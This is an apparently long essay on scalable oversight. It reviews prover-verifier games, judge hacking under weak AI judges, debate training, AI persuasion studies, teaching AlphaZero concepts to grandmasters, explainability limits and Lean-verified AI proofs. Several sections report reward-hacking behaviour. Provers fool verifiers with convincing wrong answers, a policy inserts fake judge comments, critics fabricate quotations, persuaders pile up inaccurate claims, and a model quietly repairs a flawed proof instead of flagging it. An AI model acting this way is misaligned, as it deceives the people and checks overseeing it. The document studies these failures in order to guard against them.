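The difference in ability between the two models also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to follow. Training with a verifier as large as the prover didn't produce legible solutions either. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check anything, and that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself.

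They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, which is closest to what Christiano assumed. They continued each round until fewer than 20 per cent of the prover's answers were right. This generally took longer in later rounds, and with some later verifiers the prover's accuracy did not fall that far in all 8,000 steps. But the team could retrain the verifier only because they knew the true answers. Without those answers, a developer would have seen the verifier's scores rise while the prover's accuracy fell.

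### Solving first and explaining afterwards

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60 per cent for the helpful prover and about 80 per cent for the model trained only for correctness.

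Part of the tax may arise because the prover worked out the answer in the same text that the verifier read, so pressure to write clearly could interfere with its reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model solve the problem in whatever way worked best and another turn the result into something people could check.

Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They first trained a *solver* only to get answers right, then trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers. A sneaky translator received the correct answer so that it could avoid giving it, and wrote convincing solutions with wrong answers. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

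| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

On this measure the tax has disappeared. But the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so the combined system was bound to be about as accurate as the solver. Kim and Lee observed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but did not test whether people could check them easily. They also point out that the model in the ordinary game couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may explain some of its low score. Both the solver and the translator came from Llama 2, a 2023 model.

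The translator also has to argue for the solver's wrong answers, which were 43 per cent of the total. Its translations are useful only if the checker rejects many more of the wrong answers than the right ones.

If the translations do prove legible, the method would suit an expert who can't describe how she reached a conclusion. But the translator can find a checkable argument only if one exists, and school mathematics problems always have a short one.

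### When the judge's opinion is the only reward

Both games relied on known correct answers during training. Developers most need a judge when they don't have such answers, and a model trained without them may learn *judge hacking*, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of by being right.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) measured this on school mathematics with two very small models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A second model, the judge, saw each problem and proposed solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. It never saw the true answer and didn't change during training. After 150 steps, the smaller model's results varied greatly depending on the judge.

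| Judge (parameters) | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1 billion) | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Wang gives an example of a wrong answer that the 7-billion judge accepted from the larger of the two models. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The solution correctly says that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28. It then adds the three numbers:

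5 + 8 + 28 = 31

The total should be 41, and the judge could have found the error by doing one addition. Every earlier step is right, and the solution reads like the work of someone who knows how to solve the problem.

Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the true answers instead of the judges' verdicts. The 1.5-billion model gained about 5 percentage points, so the judges' errors probably explain why it had not improved under them. The 0.5-billion model gained only about 2 points, which could be chance, so its failure to improve under the judges isn't good evidence against them. The falls to 2 and 9 per cent are too large to explain in this way. The fall to 25 per cent is less certain, because Wang measured it on only 200 problems.

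Every judge in the table was larger than the model it judged, so a system doesn't need to be more capable than its judge to fool it. Across 12 pairings, judges that were initially better at telling right from wrong tended to be fooled less in the end. Two planned comparisons also gave evidence against the idea that judge hacking is faster when the judge is only slightly ahead of the model. But 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of the judge's own ability from the effect of the gap between judge and model. The longest training runs in Wang's single-author paper had only 250 steps, so the results may not carry over to large models.

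### A critic that earns what the solver loses

In a debate, an opponent gains by correcting an error, for example by pointing out that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this helps during training, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in a competition for American school students, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the true answers only to measure the results.

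The same model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge then gave eight separate verdicts on whether her final answer was right. If six favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only Alice's solution.

Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's or the critic's. About 90 per cent of her solutions contained them when training was 30 per cent complete, and almost all did by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

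With Bob, she did not use these tricks late in training, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer. The table gives the highest accuracy under each reward on problems outside the training set.

| Reward | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.74% |
| True answers | 77.30% |

Replacing the judge with true answers would have added 4.67 percentage points, and adding a critic gained 2.11. The share of the gap that debate recovered was therefore

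(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than how long the accuracy lasted. As training continued, accuracy stayed close to its peak with a critic but declined without one. In the second case, a developer who had no true answers would not have known when to stop training.

In early trials, critics that did not train alongside Alice gave no such benefit. More debate helped when the team weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy then held up best if Alice could reply to Bob's critique, less well if she couldn't, and worst without Bob. Yet neither side argued in the way the researchers had hoped. Bob often made up quotations from Alice's solution, and she answered in capital letters and accused him of misconduct.

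### Why the critiques had to be short

The benefit of debate also depended on a word limit for Bob. Without one, his critiques became much longer and he soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. If Bob wins whatever Alice writes, her reward no longer depends on whether she is right, so she can't learn from it.

The team tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and lowered Bob's reward when he exceeded them. This kept the contest balanced, though at 150 words he began to use bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated again. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in a similar way.

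A critic can point out a wrong sum in far fewer than 150 words, and the judge can check it. The word limit is therefore long enough when a dispute comes down to one easily tested point, as it did with the list of 1,024 numbers. But a critic could hardly use 150 words to explain a flaw in an accelerator design to a minister who first had to learn the concepts involved. Kenton and colleagues accept that the limit prevents Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. They want to find a protocol, or a strong enough judge, that makes longer explanations safe.

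A further experiment tested whether Bob could convince the judge of the truth. The team used the true answers to calculate his rewards and had him respond to solutions from a fixed version of Alice. He learned to classify her answers accurately as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when he had to bring the judge to the right verdict. Models in OpenAI's 2022 experiments were similarly better at telling good answers from bad than at critiquing them. Here, though, Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too erratic, for Bob to learn what worked.

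Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues that turned out less well. A model again learned mathematics from a weaker judge with the help of a critic, and its solutions became more accurate. But the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues think the results may differ because the problems were so easy for Wells's model at the start that the researchers had to limit how long it could reason. This is a rival team's explanation, and the experiments differed in other ways, including the models. The results may also be more alike than they seem, since Bob also exploited the judge when there was no word limit.

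### Persuading people with more claims

People also seem to be more easily persuaded by someone who says more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared how persuasive AI systems and people are in written conversations. The models were told to persuade by providing information but had no special training for it. In the main comparison, British participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human persuader.

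The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching that let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said reduced its lead to 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

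The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the team restricted AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Shorter messages also cut the number of factual claims AI made from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is much like the effect of Bob's word limit, except that these judges were people.

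Persuasiveness followed the total number of claims more closely than the number of accurate ones. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. If listeners had discounted the false claims, the accurate ones should have predicted persuasion better. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

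This is weaker evidence about soundness than the experiments with an answer key. Political opinions usually have no agreed right answer, and the participants weren't trying to find one. They also heard only one side, whereas Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate when both sides could use them. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team contacted again five to ten months later, though that wouldn't undo a decision someone had already made, such as approving an accelerator.

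An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested more directly whether making a model more persuasive makes it less accurate. Its experiments involved 76,977 people. In one, a reward model trained to predict changes of opinion chose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With openly available Llama models, this moved opinions a further 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Instructions to argue with facts and evidence reduced accuracy more. They made one version of GPT-4o more persuasive, but only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent under other instructions.

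The false claims seem to have been a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. When the 2025 team told a model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Training on examples of successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points and left persuasiveness about the same. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that false claims were more persuasive than true ones. Training a model to change minds may therefore do little to reward lying, but it also does little to reward fact-checking.

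## Teaching people concepts that a machine found

Under his word limit, Bob could point out a wrong sum but not teach the judge a new idea. In his Arbital post, Christiano required that an explanation be able to introduce concepts the person has never met. If the case for an accelerator rests on such a concept, the official has to learn it before she can check the case. A physicist can teach her if physicists already know the concept, but an AI system may have found one that nobody knows yet.

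### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

Chess provides an unusually direct test of whether people can learn such concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

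AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, one list per layer. A search program uses the network's estimates to look ahead at moves and replies. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a set of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. The weights can be pictured as a direction in the space of all the values the layer's numbers could take.

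The team concentrated on two late layers. There, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than positions from grandmasters' games, which suggested that the layers held something absent from human play. The search for a concept then went as follows:

1. The team took a position and found the line of play that AlphaZero preferred, along with lines that its search rated clearly worse.
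2. They looked for weights that scored the preferred line higher at every step. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which were (4, 7, 2) in the preferred line and (4, 3, 2) in a worse one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would score them 7 and 3. Many sets of weights can fit a real layer, so the method chooses the smallest in total size, which leaves most weights at zero.
3. They found other positions whose best lines fitted the same weights, to use as examples of the concept.
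4. They trained another AI, which didn't know the concept, on the examples. They kept the concept only if this student got better at such positions, and they used training on random positions as a comparison.
5. They checked whether the directions found in AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept better than those found in human games. If not, they discarded it as probably not new.

The teachability test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000. The study therefore can't show that a typical concept in AlphaZero is teachable. Many of the rejected candidates may have been meaningless, but some may have been real ideas that a student can't learn from examples.

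One surviving concept appears in a position where White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to White's first row to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

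### What the grandmasters learned

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each first tried some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and finally tried a new set of puzzles. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles in all. The table gives the percentages from the 2023 version. The counts in brackets assume that each player's puzzles were divided equally among the three stages, which fits the percentages.

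| Player | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four players improved, and their combined total rose from 13 matches in 52 to 24 in 52. If the puzzles were independent and equally hard, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 per cent of the time. But the puzzles came in groups that shared a concept, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle.

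The more serious weakness is that Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of people. The final puzzles differed from the first ones and may have been easier. The players may also have improved through practice, or worked out what kind of answer the puzzles required. A grandmaster who has watched AlphaZero reject the obvious attack several times might start looking for quiet moves everywhere, without having learned any particular concept. A second group who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions would have helped separate these explanations. The paper does describe such a comparison for the AI student.

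The players commented on the puzzles in their own words, and Schut and colleagues took the comments as evidence that the players understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. But the scores measured only which moves the players chose, not whether they could say what they had learned. A stricter test would have required each player to state the idea, predict where it would fail, or teach it to a colleague who had seen none of the examples. Schut and colleagues found the concepts difficult to name without oversimplifying them. They described the concept involving the retreating queen roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which is too general to be much help in finding the move.

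So the grandmasters probably learned the way Polanyi's medical students did, by seeing cases. This could make them better players without enabling them to justify a move to someone else.

The lessons also had a soundness problem, because an answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's. If AlphaZero had systematically misjudged some kind of position, the lessons would have taught that mistake. This matters little in chess, because AlphaZero's results show that its judgement is generally good and a grandmaster can test a plan by playing it out. But an official who learned about accelerators only from a system's own examples would become more likely to approve its designs, whether or not they were good. To be justified in approving them, she would also need a way to test what she had been taught.

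### Coining words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues didn't need language because they relied on champions' ability to learn from patterns. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will often need new words. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even when they seem to share a concept. They give the example of a famous move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the game of Go, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and say that nobody has yet understood the idea behind it.

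A familiar label can hide a difference between a machine's concept and the human one. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, to remind people that it may not match what they mean by sentiment. Similarly, if a system tells a judge that a design is "safe", she may think she has followed the argument when she has only recognised the word.

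They think a good new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. It can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

To try this out, they added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google. A model represents each word by a list of numbers. They trained only the new word's list, so Gemma behaved exactly as before whenever the word was absent. Each training example was a prompt containing the word and two responses, one of which fitted the intended meaning better.

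Two of the three experiments taught human ideas to the model. In one, the new word replaced "ensure" in requests for a response of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. The ordinary model never met the length requirements on the test requests, but with the new word it met them much more often. The other experiment taught the model to vary its answers. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen target, while ten random guesses would have a 69 per cent chance. A word trained to mean "different from the last answer" made the guesses much more varied.

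The remaining experiment aimed to convey a concept from the machine to people. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a word to stand for whatever distinguished the responses it scored high from those it scored low. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one, but when they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused on the grounds that the recipe might be unsafe. Across 50 responses of each kind, Gemma gave the "good" ones an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2.

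A person who reads these responses can guess that Gemma's concept of quality includes rich language and excludes refusals. But nobody tested whether people learned the word, for instance by asking them to predict Gemma's scores for new responses. Someone can also use the word to get longer answers without knowing what it represents in the model, so successful control doesn't show understanding. The experiments are much stronger evidence that a model can learn a new word from people than that people can learn one from a model.

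Hewitt and colleagues also concede to their critics that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept, although the description could be long and cumbersome. In that case, a new word makes the concept easier to use but doesn't let people express something they couldn't express before. If a concept takes ten hours to learn and saves 20 minutes of explanation each time it comes up, it takes 30 uses to recover the time spent learning it. A physicist will soon use it that often, but an official who has one design to approve may not.

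### What a simpler explanation must leave out

A mathematical argument seems to set a firmer limit than time does. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an AI model as a function *f* that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as a function *g* that imitates *f* and is simple enough for people to interpret. Rao measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, *K*(*g*), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *g*, however long that program takes to run.

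His complexity gap theorem says that for some constant *c*, which depends only on the programming language:

if *K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*, then *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) for at least one input *x*

The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. If *g* gave the same output as *f* for every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *f* couldn't be more complex than *g*. The theorem applies to every future method of producing explanations of this kind.

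The theorem guarantees only one disagreement between a model and a simpler explanation of it. Suppose a model decides on loans from 20 yes-or-no facts, which can occur in 1,048,576 combinations. It follows a short rule except for 1,000 scattered combinations, where it does the opposite. If the exceptions have no pattern, listing them takes about 11,500 bits, so the rule alone is far simpler than the model. Yet the rule gives the model's answer for 99.9 per cent of the combinations. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a commentary on the theorem, adds that the disagreements may never come up in practice. An explanation of a model that reads retinal scans might fail only for combinations of measurements that no eye could produce.

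Rao goes further and argues that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error. He claims to prove that the error must become significant as the model grows more complex than the explanation. But his bound applies to the error on the worst input, and it is the smallest possible difference between a correct output and an incorrect one. That bound doesn't grow with the model's complexity, and the loan rule shows how small the average error can be.

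A model whose yes-or-no answers were random would be hard to simplify, because there would be no rule to find. Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers would then almost always be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. That claim is too strong, because someone could list three-quarters of the answers and, for all the rest, give whichever answer is more common among them. This would be wrong for at most an eighth of the inputs. His argument does work for explanations less than about 18 per cent as long as the table. But a model that has learned anything useful about the world isn't random, so it is unclear how close real models come to this case.

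The theorem may not concern justification at all. The factors that show 8,051 isn't prime are just as short when an enormous neural network finds them as when a pocket calculator does, and they don't imitate the system that found them. How long a justification has to be depends on the conclusion and on what the judge already knows. Even explanations that do imitate a model can be simpler if they cover fewer inputs. Rao proves that an explanation of a given complexity can imitate a model at least as well, on average, near particular inputs as over the whole range.

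His theorem matters more when the judge's task is to predict a system. If a government wants to approve a system once and let it make thousands of decisions, a simple account of its behaviour will be wrong somewhere, and someone has to find out where. The theorem also matters when a person wants to learn a machine's concept well enough to classify every new case as the machine does, because she has to learn everything that distinguishes it from similar but simpler concepts.

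### How much a judge would have to learn

The chess study gives a rough idea of how much information it can take to learn a concept. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so learning the right one provides about five bits. If the grandmasters studied 12 or 16 examples each, the first moves provided 60 to 80 bits, and the full solutions perhaps a few hundred. The choice of positions must have provided some information too. Even so, the total is tiny compared with the information in AlphaZero's network. If the grandmasters learned real concepts, they must already have had most of the knowledge they needed, including a sense of how pieces cooperate and when a king is in danger. The examples could only direct them to a new combination of ideas they already had.

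How hard a concept is to teach depends on what the learner already knows. Kolmogorov complexity leaves this out, because it measures the length of the shortest program that computes a function on a computer with no prior knowledge. Changing the computer changes every function's complexity by at most a fixed amount, which Rao treats as negligible for functions that are complex enough. Between people, the corresponding difference can be what someone learns over an entire education, which is too much to neglect. A few examples may be enough for a world champion, but a beginner would first need to become a strong player.

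People could arguably learn any machine concept by building it up from familiar ones, and some evidence from chess supports this view. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could accurately predict many human concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's network, although the network was not trained on human games. Schut and colleagues also found that the new concepts often combined known ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. They suspect that people learn too firmly which ideas belong in which positions.

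Learning the concepts can still take prohibitively long. Suppose one concept in the accelerator argument rests on three others that the official doesn't know, each of these on three more, and so on down through five levels. She would have to learn 364 concepts, which at two hours each would take 728 hours, or about 18 weeks of full-time study. If the concepts overlap, so that no level contains more than ten different ones, she needs only 43 and can finish in 86 hours. Physics students benefit from this kind of overlap because they use energy and momentum in every later course. A machine's concepts may overlap less with one another or with what people already teach.

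The opposing view is that some concepts have no such structure, because they summarise more experience than a judge can acquire. Barnes and Christiano's expert, who trusts a method because it has worked on a thousand problems, is a mild example. A system's concept might summarise a million cases and be impossible to reduce to a shorter rule. A person who studied one case a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than eight years to see them all, and would also have to remember them well enough to use them.

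Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level, and found signs that machines may move away from human concepts in later stages of processing. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the network's early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy in its deeper layers. The deeper layers may hold ideas that people would find alien, or they may hold familiar ideas in a form that the researchers' methods couldn't detect. In either case, we can't tell from these results how long people would take to learn the ideas.

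The two views are compatible if every concept can be taught in principle but some would take longer than anyone has. No one yet knows how many of the concepts that matter for real decisions people could learn quickly from what they already know. The AlphaZero study can't settle this, because its concepts were chosen for being easy to teach and its students were among the best prepared alive. Even those students chose a different move from AlphaZero in 28 of the final 52 puzzles.

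A judge may not need to master a concept to check one use of it. A grandmaster who has no name for the idea behind the queen's retreat can still try Black's best replies and see whether White keeps the advantage. To do the same for an accelerator, the official would need a reliable simulation or a smaller machine on which she could test a prediction based on the unfamiliar concept.

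## Relying on conclusions without following the argument

A grandmaster can test a chess move without understanding the idea behind it, but sometimes only a machine can test it. In other cases nobody can test the conclusion, and the judge accepts it because its source has usually been right.

### A proof that nobody could read through

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Their proof rules out a smallest map that needs a fifth colour. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of regions and showed that such a map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that none of these arrangements could occur in it, because a four-colouring of some smaller map could always be turned into one for the whole map. That part took more than a thousand hours of computer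 time, and nobody could go through it by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that mathematicians can go through all of it and see for themselves that it works. Appel and Haken's readers had to trust a computer run, which Tymoczko compared to an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives proofs they can follow. Later he reports that he has checked a proof that is too long to write out, and the others begin to accept "Simon says" as part of a proof. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer had the same form, and was better only because people had good evidence that computers are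 reliable.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that people need to survey an argument to tell whether it is a proof, but that this doesn't make surveyability part of what a proof is. On his view, Appel and Haken had only found a new way to check proofs. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980) objected that mathematicians had long relied on calculations, and on evidence that whoever carried them out was reliable. If the four-colour theorem rests partly on experience, many older theorems do too.

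A judge can leave this dispute open, because both sides agree that she is relying on the machine. She needs to know how strong the evidence is that the machine is reliable. In 1976, the machine was running a program written for one problem.

### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* replaces such special programs with one checker for every proof. The four-colour theorem was checked this way in 2005, according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* recounts that 12 referees spent four years on it and declared themselves 99 per cent sure. The remaining doubt gave Hales a reason to have a computer check the proof,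 a project he began in 2003 and finished in 2014.

Most of the recent work uses Lean. An author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A large part of the software expands the author's shorthand into elementary logical steps, and a much smaller part, the *kernel*, rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The kernel applies the same check whether the author was a person, an honest AI or a dishonest one.

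But the kernel checks only the theorem that somebody typed. Suppose an author wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. Lean would then accept a one-line proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number, but the real conjecture would remain unproved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also warns that an author can add false axioms or skip part of a proof with a placeholder. Software can list the axioms and placeholders, but an expert has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims.

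In November 2026 mathematicians carried out this procedure on a very large proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November he published a proof consisting of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, on four grounds:

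- The statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They ran on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original.

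Using several checkers matters because Lean has had bugs, including one that let its kernel accept an invalid proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another. Goldman's novice had trouble establishing this kind of independence between two oncologists. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs, relative to standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

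Xataka reports that the formal statement of the hypothesis fits on one line and that one checker finished checking the proof in 28 minutes. A number theorist who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true has to understand that line and the definitions behind it, but none of the 17 million lines below it. Obfuscation can't hide a flawed step here, because the kernel checks every step instead of a sample.

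### What OpenAI's proofs have established

OpenAI's releases show how much depends on the remaining human check. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had settled a famous question about the equations of fluid motion by proving that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that the result allows a smooth external force to act on the fluid. The search took 88 hours, and writing and checking a Lean version of the proof took another 17.

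On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean code could contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

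Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, estimates that about 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* gives 42 per cent for the main results. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

Even when a paper comes with Lean code, the code may not prove the paper's main theorem. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, Buzzard counts 290 results with Lean code and finds that in about 38 of them, or 13 per cent, the code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean" would have wrongly concluded that the code proved the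 conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression was that it had published some of the code unfinished. Buzzard wrote that by 12 November nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on the collection.

Outsiders did check the statement of one later result. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined, which is the first half of another famous problem. Five external physicists compared about a million lines of Lean with the problem and accepted the result on 10 November. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The physicists did roughly what a judge in Christiano's position would hope to do. They understood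 the question, left the argument to a machine, and had good reason to accept the answer.

### When the code and the paper differ

A Lean proof supports its theorem, but it may give no support to the written argument beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra was given a flawed proof that factors an expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this product equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The claim was true and the code was correct, but the proof the user had asked about was still wrong. Requiring a model to keep revising until Lean accepts its code encourages it to repair a flawed argument instead of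 reporting the flaw.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives and the closest Lean theorem needs five, which makes the Lean result weaker. At another, the code reaches a different bound by a different method. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

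The mismatch is harmless to someone who needs only the theorem, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, because nobody has verified that step. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem. That is a worst-case result, and they still compared two long arguments by hand, though they describe the work as delicate and very time-consuming.

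### Proved but not explained

Mathematicians have mostly not found the new proofs explanatory. At a meeting in London on 29 October, many complained that AI companies were publishing papers that Hindustan Times describes as "almost impenetrable to human minds". theHigherGeometer quotes a commentator who found most, perhaps all, of OpenAI's manuscripts hard to read even for experts. A colleague had asked Claude to rewrite one and got a better version. This resembles the division of work between a solver and a translator and has the same weakness, because someone must still check that the readable version is correct.

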